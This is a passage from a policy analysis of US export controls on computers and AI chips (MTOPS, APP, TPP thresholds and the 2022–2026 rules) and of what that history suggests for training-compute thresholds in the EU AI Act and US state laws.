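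A license requirement can affect exports even when no application is denied. Companies may withdraw applications they expect to be denied, or never apply, and an approved license can carry conditions on how the buyer uses the machine. The share of applications that companies withdrew rose from 14 percent to 62 percent between the two years, and GAO does not explain why.

Notification also took up officials' time. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counts 938 proposed exports to apparently civilian buyers under the ten-day procedure that Congress created in 1997.

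Estimates of lost sales are much weaker. Kuttner cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls cost American companies $9.3 billion a year, but that figure covers all controlled goods, not just computers. The Academy also found, again for all controlled goods, that an average license application took 54 days and that 5 percent took more than 100. Kuttner says Japan's trade ministry needed two or three days.

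Kuttner reports that Japanese salesmen promised supercomputer buyers less red tape, but does not say how many sales American companies lost this way. In the acknowledgments, Kuttner thanks representatives of Intel, two manufacturers' associations and the US Chamber of Commerce for background information, so some of this evidence probably came from companies that wanted looser controls.

When GAO asked manufacturers in 1998, however, no American subsidiary abroad claimed to be losing sales to foreign competitors because export rules delayed its deliveries. The companies' answer is more convincing because they had an interest in reporting such losses. But by then the 1996 rule had removed the licensing requirement for most sales, so this is weak evidence about earlier years.

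The market at stake was also small, at least by 2004. American companies exported $780 million in computers and components to China that year, about 3 percent of their worldwide exports of these goods, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. License applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to $35 million in fiscal year 2004. But some buyers may have stopped asking. Kuttner wrote that Israel was developing its own supercomputer because it could not buy an American one for its technical university.

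### What early increases cost

Raising a threshold too early lets a foreign military buy a computer that it could not yet get any other way. According to GAO, this could have happened in 1996. China's best confirmed computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000. The new limit for civilian buyers was almost three times the Chinese figure.

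Most of the computers that American companies exported were slower than the limit allowed. About 85 percent of those above 2,000 MTOPS that they sold worldwide between January 1996 and September 1997 ran at no more than 5,000, close to the Stanford study's lower bound for 1996. If the study was right, controls could not have kept most of these machines from a determined buyer. The government is more likely to have released the other 15 percent too early, although most exports went to Tier 1 countries.

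The buyer mainly gains time. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded in 2001 that faster computers let weapons designers finish studies sooner and attempt some that slower machines cannot handle, which shortens the path to a full-scale test. A year's head start could matter a great deal for such work, but it matters much less if slower machines are good enough. American engineers, for example, designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray. The January 1996 rule had already let civilian buyers in China get a computer of that speed without an individual license, so the ability to do that work did not depend on any of the later increases.

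Raising a threshold late seems less risky than raising it early in one respect, because officials can raise a limit at any time but can seldom recover an exported computer. This favors waiting only where a control still works, and nobody measured the effects of the early increases. A 1985 Defense Department directive required a yearly assessment of the total effects of technology transfers, and a 1999 law required similar studies. GAO found in 2002 that the department had not completed them.

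## 2022 to 2026: a new threshold for AI chips

The general limit rose to 70 WT in March 2023, but Commerce had already introduced a second threshold in October 2022 for the chips that train and run AI models. It did so without waiting for the other Wassenaar members. Almost every earlier revision loosened the controls on computers, but revisions to the AI-chip rules have both tightened and loosened them.

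### Why weighted teraflops miss AI chips

APP, which officials designed with scientific simulation in mind, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI models do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because they need less precision and a chip can fit many more arithmetic units if each handles shorter numbers.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives its H200 a peak speed of 67 teraflops for 64-bit numbers and 989.5 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. The APP formula uses only the first figure:

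0.3 × 67 = 20.1 WT

One H200 therefore reaches less than a third of the general limit. A server with four H200s would reach about 80 WT if it counts as a single shared-memory computer, so the limit can still cover some AI servers. But it covers them because of their 64-bit speed, which a chip designer can cut without making the chip worse at AI. Nvidia's newer B300 has more than twice the H200's 16-bit speed but only about 1.25 teraflops at 64 bits, which gives it an APP of less than 0.4 WT.

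### The October 2022 test

The first restrictions on AI chips came in letters from the Commerce Department. In 2022 Nvidia and its competitor AMD announced that the letters required them to get licenses before selling their fastest chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Computer manufacturers that used these chips received no letters and wanted to know whether the restrictions applied to them. When asked about this in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary in charge, declined to discuss the letters and said that the newly published rule now applied. This public rule replaced the letters within weeks, whereas the unpublished supercomputer test of the 1980s had lasted seven years.

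The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Processing performance of at least 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.
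- **A link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second.** This is the total rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips, not counting its working memory.

The second condition concerned the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Developers train large models on clusters of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links is less useful to them. A computer or circuit board containing even one controlled chip also needed a license.

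In 1996 the government had set different limits for civilian and military buyers in China. The 2022 rule applied to all Chinese buyers, and officials would presume that most applications should be denied. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it too hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

The bureau said China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations, and monitor its citizens. Kendler said officials chose the figure of 4,800 because they wanted to cover only the most advanced chips that existed at the time. This is consistent with the A100's processing performance of 4,992 and link speed of exactly 600.

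Kendler also said that the United States, which had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over its competitors in such technologies, now wanted "as large of a lead as possible." In the 1990s, a fixed limit became out of date as computers improved. Under the new policy, officials could leave the limit at 4,800 while American chips got faster, and the gap between the chips available to American and Chinese buyers would widen.

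A separate part of the rule covered chips and other goods for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The 64-bit figure is more than 400 times the peak speed that 70 WT allows for an ordinary computer. But this definition counts all processors in that space, whether or not they share memory, so it includes clusters that APP leaves out.

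### Chips designed to fit under the limit

A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, which it sold as the H800. The H800 had more than three times the processing performance that the rule allowed for a chip with fast links.

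| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China under 2022 test | License for China under 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

*Speeds are from Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns apply each test to every chip, including chips that came out later.*

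Like Nvidia, Intel released slower versions of its AI chips for China, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap. It had learned from press reports, public comments and intelligence that chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it controlled. The new test dropped link speed. (In reply to one comment, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the link-speed condition, but the new limits don't include it.)

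The threshold stayed at 4,800, but more chips now needed a license. In the 1990s, companies had wanted officials to know about the faster products they were planning, because those products were their best argument for a higher limit. Now officials had to find out for themselves which chips companies were designing to stay below the limit.

### How to calculate TPP and performance density

The 2023 rule renamed the measure Total Processing Performance (TPP) and defined it more precisely, because exporters had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an operation. The bureau worked on the definition with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which had also developed APP. They considered writing a practitioner's guide, as the bureau had done in 2006, but decided to simplify the rule instead.

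The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections, contains the formula:

*TPP* = 2 × *MacTOPS* × *bit length*

*MacTOPS* is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can complete per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

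For the H200, 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits means 494.75 trillion steps per second, so

*TPP* = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip. Under the rule, exporters ignore this figure.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters. The H200's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The 2023 rule combined the two measures into two levels of control:

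| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to less than 4,800 | 1.6 to less than 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to less than 5.92 |

*A chip falls under a level if it meets both conditions in any one row. A chip that meets the conditions for both levels falls under the upper one.*

The density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of about 811 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 5.92. If the manufacturer instead makes three smaller chips, each with a third of the area and a TPP of 1,600, the density is still 5.92 and all three are controlled. To get below the density limit, the manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which costs more.

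For chips at the lower level, an exporter could notify Commerce instead of applying for a license, and Commerce had 25 days to object. This resembled the ten-day notice Congress created for computers in 1997. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and eligible for the notice procedure above it.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2. The rules no longer limited link speed, so the H20 could have faster links than the A100. It can also read data from memory very quickly, which TPP does not measure but which matters for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 as well, again without first publishing a new limit. Three months later it assured the company that it would grant the licenses.

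### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and for buyers that met security conditions. It also controlled the trained weights of the largest AI models, defined by a threshold on training compute. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

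The diffusion rule introduced limits on the combined TPP of the chips a buyer or country received. A buyer in most countries could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual license, equal to about 1,700 chips as fast as the H200. Most countries also had a total allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 such chips. A cap on the total addresses clustering directly, unlike the MTOPS and APP limits on single computers, but officials have to track what every buyer and country has received.

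The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements. In guidance issued more than a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described this as a policy of non-enforcement. The bureau also warned exporters that an older requirement was still in force. Since November 2023, they have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

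### Case-by-case licenses for the H200

President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, with no public comment period. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a license, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will deny it.

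These limits closely match the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names alongside the H200. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the chip's TPP, an even closer fit than the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was for the 32-processor Itanium server.

The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also list any remote users in China and several other countries.

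The bureau said the change was necessary to preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not explain how selling faster chips to China would preserve those benefits, or estimate what Chinese developers could do with the chips. GAO had criticized similar omissions in the justifications for the computer thresholds. The law requires a report to Congress before a computer threshold is raised, but this requirement does not cover AI chips.

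In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the rule would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They conclude that the sales would help Chinese companies train better models in the short term, and that the conditions would be hard to enforce once the chips were in China.

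### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data center abroad. In October 2023, the bureau cited credible reports of Chinese companies using restricted chips this way and asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules.

The January 2026 rule addresses remote use only for chips exported to China or Macau, whose buyers must screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized access. Tang and Tran describe renting chips in the cloud as one of the easiest ways around the controls. Renting is harder to police than the A800 and H800 were, because those chips' slower links were easy to find in their specifications, while the user of a rented chip may be hiding behind an intermediary. In early 2026 it was also unclear whether export-control law, which Congress wrote with shipments in mind, covered rentals.

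The House of Representatives tried to settle the legal question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority to cloud computing. Similar proposals had circulated in earlier years. The bill had not become law when Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026.

Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted noted that a customer could avoid a limit on rented computing power by dividing one large job among about ten clusters. To detect this, the limit would have to be about ten times lower, and cloud companies would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers.

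### No date for the next review

None of the AI-chip rules from 2022 to January 2026 sets a date for reviewing the chip limits or ties them to the best chip on sale. In 2023 the bureau promised to review the controls "on an ongoing basis" and acknowledged it might need to reconsider the numbers over time. In October 2023, press reports predicted updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Commerce made a similar promise about supercomputers in 1990 but did not keep to the schedule.

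The January 2026 rule refers to the market in two ways, but neither updates the TPP limit, which stays at 21,000. Chips qualify only if they were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the 50 percent cap depends on American sales. If Nvidia stops selling the H200 there, the number it can send to China stops growing.

### Who lobbied for what

The main arguments over the 2022 rule appear in public comments, which the bureau answered without naming the commenters. Critics argued that American companies spent their Chinese revenue on research that kept them ahead. They also warned that controls without allied support would alienate trading partners. The bureau accepted that trade with China was important but said it would still impose controls it considered necessary. Supporters wanted the bureau to go further, for example by restricting American investors who helped China's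 chip industry.

Nvidia has openly campaigned against the controls. It called the diffusion rule "misguided" when it came out, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. Congress left the proposal out of the defense act it passed in December 2025, though the January 2026 rule includes a similar condition.

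The AI developer Anthropic urged Commerce in April 2025 to keep the diffusion rule and to reduce the number of chips that buyers in most countries could get without a license. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in tighter controls. Nearly all the organized commercial lobbying in the 1990s was for looser controls, but some of the companies that use the chips now want tighter ones.

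### Ordinary processors reach the limit

Commerce wrote the limits for specialized AI chips, but general-purpose processors are starting to reach them. CSET analyzed more than 900 products and found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen Intel Xeon server processors appeared to fall under the notice procedure.

The bureau probably did not intend this. It did not list general-purpose processors as examples in the AI-chip entry, but it included them in a separate anti-terrorism entry that it revised at the same time. Manufacturers have since added circuits to these processors for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, so that a server can run a model without sending the data to another chip.

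CSET also says it is unclear which clock speed exporters should use for these processors. Suppose a server processor has 64 cores, each completing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimeters of advanced circuitry. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, it has a TPP of about 1,992 and a density of 1.3, so it is not controlled. At 2.9 gigahertz, which it can reach with all cores running, it has a TPP of about 3,041 and a density of 2.0, which puts it in the lower level. If its successors' TPP doubles every two years from 3,041, it will pass 4,800 in about 16 months.

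Consumer products have exceeded the AI-chip limit, just as workstations exceeded a limit meant for supercomputers in 1993. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, had a total processing performance (TPP) above the limit of 4,800, so the company made a slower version for China.

CSET expects that manufacturers could easily disable the matrix circuits in processors for China, but it warns that controls on such common products could push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China. If the processors were exempt, however, Chinese companies could use them to run models and save their scarcer AI chips for training.

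### Are the MTOPS problems coming back?

In *H200*, James Lewis, a technology policy analyst and former government official, argues that the AI-chip controls are repeating the failure of MTOPS. He writes that buyers could combine slower chips under the old limits, that officials constantly had to update the numbers as chips improved, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own industry. He expects the same outcome this time and thinks the United States would do better to capture the Chinese market.

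He is right that slower chips can still add up. About seven H20s match the TPP of one H200. But the comparison with MTOPS is weaker on supply. By 2000 anyone could build a cluster from parts sold around the world. If Tang and Tran's figures are right, China in 2026 could make fewer than half as many H200-class chips as the new rule would let it buy. A control on these chips can therefore still withhold computing power that China cannot quickly replace.

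Officials had to keep raising the MTOPS limits because they wanted to control only machines that were still scarce. If the aim is the largest possible lead, they don't need to raise the AI-chip limit every time a faster chip comes out, but they do need to close gaps and decide how to treat ordinary processors. The number of major rules since 2022 suggests that Lewis is right about the workload.

Lewis's point about Chinese industry is the hardest to answer. Commerce acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity. But selling more chips to China may not prevent that. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips too, and they see no sign that access to the H200 has changed Beijing's plan to become self-sufficient. If they are right, the controls may have strengthened China's motive to build its own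 chips, but lifting the controls now would not remove that motive.

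## What the record suggests for AI training-compute thresholds

A performance threshold for export limits how fast a computer can be, while a training-compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train an AI model, however long the job takes and however many chips share it. Developers therefore can't avoid it by linking slower machines, as buyers could with the MTOPS limits. But a training-compute threshold is still a fixed number in a fast-moving market, and someone has to decide when to change it.

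Training a language model typically uses 20 to 60 percent of the chips' peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre. At 40 percent, a single Nvidia H200 would take about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in European Union law, and ten thousand of them would take about a month.

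### The thresholds and who can change them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

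Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission also "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. After consulting experts from the member states, it does so through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power lawmakers have given it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, then has three months to block the change, and either can extend that period by three months.

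The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This threshold was easier to change, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission raised it tenfold between its preliminary approach and the final guidelines. The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. If the company can't estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Because this figure is a fraction of the threshold, it should change when the threshold does, which would avoid the kind of oversight that left the 500-MTOPS exemption useless for eight years.

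The first American training-compute threshold lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and directed Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a rule. While the order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

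California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the legislature can change the threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

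### The debate over 10²⁵

Pressure to raise the EU threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September.

In October the Commission's research centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who recommended a threshold of 10²⁶. They thought 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

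In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. A broad amendment of the AI Act took effect on July 27 but left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. The rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2.

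So at least a year passed between the first reported pressure and the start of enforcement, all of it during the stage when the government decides what it wants. This stage was also the slowest in four of the six export-control cases with known dates.

A year's delay in revising a threshold matters more for AI training compute than it did for computers in the 1990s. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, doubling every five to six months. The main computer threshold doubled about every twelve months between 1992 and 2002. If training compute keeps growing at the estimated rate, raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth.

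### Better algorithms and bigger models

Faster hardware gave governments a reason to raise export thresholds for computers, but technical progress gives them reasons to move a training-compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to catch models of a given ability has to fall. If the aim is to catch only the leading models, the threshold has to rise, because cheaper chips and larger budgets put more models above any fixed number.

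The size of the conflict depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research with an estimate of nine months.

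Let *T*₀ be the original threshold, *t* the months since then, *h* the halving time and *g* the yearly growth in the training compute of leading models. A threshold that tracks a fixed ability becomes

*T* = *T*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and one that keeps its place relative to the leading models becomes

*T* = *T*₀ × *g*^(*t*/12)

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Three years later, the formulas give these results for an original threshold of 10²⁵:

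| Aim | Assumption | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | Compute halves every 5 months | 7 × 10²² |
| Same ability | Compute halves every 8 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| Same ability | Compute halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Same place relative to leading models | Fourfold growth a year | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Same place relative to leading models | Fivefold growth a year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

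Under the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the two aims require thresholds more than a thousandfold apart. This figure is rough, because Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, and Erben and colleagues note that testing algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. But even with the slowest halving time, the thresholds would be several hundredfold apart, so better data would not remove the need to choose an aim.

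The AI Act does not quite settle that choice. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold, but does not specify whether either should raise or lower it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states more clearly that the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold has to rise, and a model as capable as the best of 2023 would eventually fall below it, even if it were still dangerous.

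Lowering the threshold to catch such models would be hard in practice. At the central estimate, the new threshold would be only about four times the 10²³ that marks a general-purpose model. At the fast end, it would fall below 10²³, so the law would presume that every general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues treat a lower threshold as a last resort because it would also cover old models unless lawmakers added a condition on training date. The export-control record offers little guidance here, since officials almost never lowered a computer threshold.

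The regulator's limited capacity is another reason for a higher threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Erben and colleagues had projected how many models would have passed 10²⁵ operations at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. The unit would therefore have anywhere from more than one person per model to more than 50 models per person.

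### Reviews that nobody has to finish

In 1990, Commerce promised to review the supercomputer threshold every year, but it did so only about as often as industry forced it to. This suggests that a promised review lapses unless someone has to act. A regular meeting can partly substitute for a legal duty, though. Wassenaar members had no legal deadline either, yet they raised the computer limit seven times in twelve years, probably because they already met every year to revise a common list and companies kept giving them reasons to raise it.

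The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51 as a statutory obligation to update the EU threshold when necessary, but no date is set, and the Commission decides when an update is necessary. California sets a date for review, but its department can only recommend changes. The legislature can ignore the recommendation, much as the Pentagon and Commerce ignored GAO's requests for a study of alternatives to MTOPS. Neither arrangement would have guaranteed an increase in 1997, when the Stanford study's lower bound was about to pass the limit, but California's would at least have put a written view on the record.

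### Where the updater gets its data

In 2002 the Bush administration raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS based on the industry's Itanium forecast, which Commerce could have tested by calling ten companies. AI regulators start from a better position than Commerce, which had no records on computers that manufacturers had not yet sold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used for training, except for free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The Commission can request those records even if a model is below 10²⁵.

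There is much less data on algorithms. Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shared detailed training information among the companies that had recently released models specialized in reasoning. Much of their guidance drew on informal conversations with AI company employees. They ask whether regulators could fund targeted experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its effect. Without this kind of research, the Commission would have to ask developers how fast their algorithms are improving, and a developer who wants a higher threshold has a reason to give a low figure.

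Even regulators who collect their own evidence may be unable to explain how they chose a threshold. In 2004 and 2005 the Departments of Defense and Energy ran benchmarks and surveyed the government's computers, but could not show GAO how this work had led them to a threshold of 0.75 WT.

### Required reports and waiting periods

The 1997 act required the President to send Congress a report justifying each threshold increase and covering three subjects. GAO found gaps in every report it reviewed, but all the increases went ahead. Requiring a justification accomplishes little if no one is responsible for rejecting inadequate ones.

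The EU's procedure makes it easier for legislators to block a new threshold, because either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act alone, whereas Congress would have had to pass a law. But the procedure is weaker in that Article 51 does not list the questions the Commission must answer when it changes the number. A member of Parliament who wanted to know how many dangerous models a threshold of 10²⁶ would release could not point to such a list.

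The 1997 act imposed a waiting period only on increases, so the American record can't show whether a wait delays a lower threshold as much as a higher one. Even for increases, the wait was rarely the main cause of delay. In the EU, the objection period applies to both increases and decreases. At recent rates, the training compute of leading models grows by 40 to 50 percent during the three-month period and at least doubles over six months. If a breakthrough suddenly made small models dangerous, lowering the threshold would take just as long as raising it, although the Commission could designate individual models in the meantime.

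Some delay in changing thresholds is useful to developers. Training runs take two to six months, and a company that starts a run below the threshold would not want a new, lower threshold to cover it before it finishes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. This would also have helped in the 1990s, when manufacturers planned products years ahead but learned of new limits only when the White House announced them.

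### What counts as training

Officials changed the MTOPS number many times while the formula behind it was going out of date, and the replacement, APP, later missed AI chips because it ignored short numbers. Training compute has a simpler formula. For most language models,

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at each step, and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Running the model on a token takes about 2 × *N* operations, and learning from the result takes about twice as many again. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent more.

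The harder question is which operations to include. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, safely below the EU threshold. But if a larger model with 500 billion active parameters wrote half of those tokens, writing them took another

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run on the main dataset. Such estimates would leave out the second figure. The AI Act is meant to count that figure, because the Act includes synthetic data among the steps that improve a model before release.

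Other techniques are harder to include in a count of training compute. A model can become more capable after release by running longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. Erben and colleagues expect every definition to encourage designs that technically comply while keeping some compute from being counted, much as Nvidia's A800 technically complied with the link-speed limit. They also found that estimates of compute for the same training run can differ by up to a factor of two, depending on the method.

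The lesson that transfers best to AI is that a metric written into law can be slow to replace. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators, but it probably could not drop compute as the basis of the presumption without new legislation. In 2002 the Bush administration likewise thought it needed new legislation to drop MTOPS. It later replaced the unit anyway, but by then the formula was fifteen years old.

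### Five updating methods applied to 1996 to 2002

Suppose that when officials set the civilian limit for Tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996, they had adopted a different rule for changing it.

The United States left threshold revisions to agency discretion, which produced a 43-month standstill followed by a burst of increases. Officials could respond quickly once they had decided to, but nothing required them to make a decision.

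**A fixed schedule** of yearly reviews would have required decisions in January of 1997, 1998 and 1999, all before the first actual increase. The 1997 review would have been well timed, because the Stanford study projected that its lower bound would pass 7,000 that year. The 1998 review would have come two months after Congress passed the 1997 act, when officials might well have reported that no change was needed. A schedule determines when officials decide but not what evidence they use. Erben and colleagues add that companies can time their projects and disclosures around a predictable review.

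**An automatic index** would have kept the limit moving without any decision, but the result depends heavily on the index:

| Rule | August 1999 | March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | 12,300 | 190,000 |
| Doubling every 18 months, the industry's figure for computing power | 37,000 | 121,000 |
| Doubling every 13 months, like the 500th-ranked supercomputer | 69,000 | 362,000 |

*Limits in MTOPS, starting from 7,000 in January 1996.*

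Both indexes would have freed more computers from control than officials did in 1999, and their thresholds would have differed threefold by 2002. Lawmakers would therefore still fight over the threshold, but they would do so when choosing the index. Erben and colleagues describe an index for AI that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would rise as models got bigger but would not account for better algorithms. A company could also raise everyone's threshold by announcing a very large run, or keep it lower by hiding one.

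**Expiry unless renewed** would have forced a decision, but its effect would have depended on what happened without one. With a two-year life, the 7,000 limit would have lapsed in January 1998. The control's supporters in Congress would have had to act at once if the lapse ended the control, while manufacturers would have had to act if it restored the old limit of 1,500. An expiry date on the 1997 act itself would have mattered more. In May 2003 the act's defenders needed only a narrow majority in the House to block repeal. To renew it, they would have needed both chambers and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The EU has chosen the opposite default for the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's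 *Chapter XI*.

**The two-bound method** of the Stanford study would have led to smaller and earlier steps. By its forecasts, the limit should have been between about 7,600 and 10,000 MTOPS in 1997 and above 16,000 by 2000. The actual limit of 20,000 in March 2000 fits that fairly well, since the next task on GAO's list, in submarine design, used a machine of about 21,000. The method would not have supported the jump to 190,000 in 2002, which exceeded the 120,000 MTOPS of a sonar application. That application needed results in real time, so clusters were a poor substitute. Officials would have had to show that buyers could already get an integrated machine of that speed, which nobody did.

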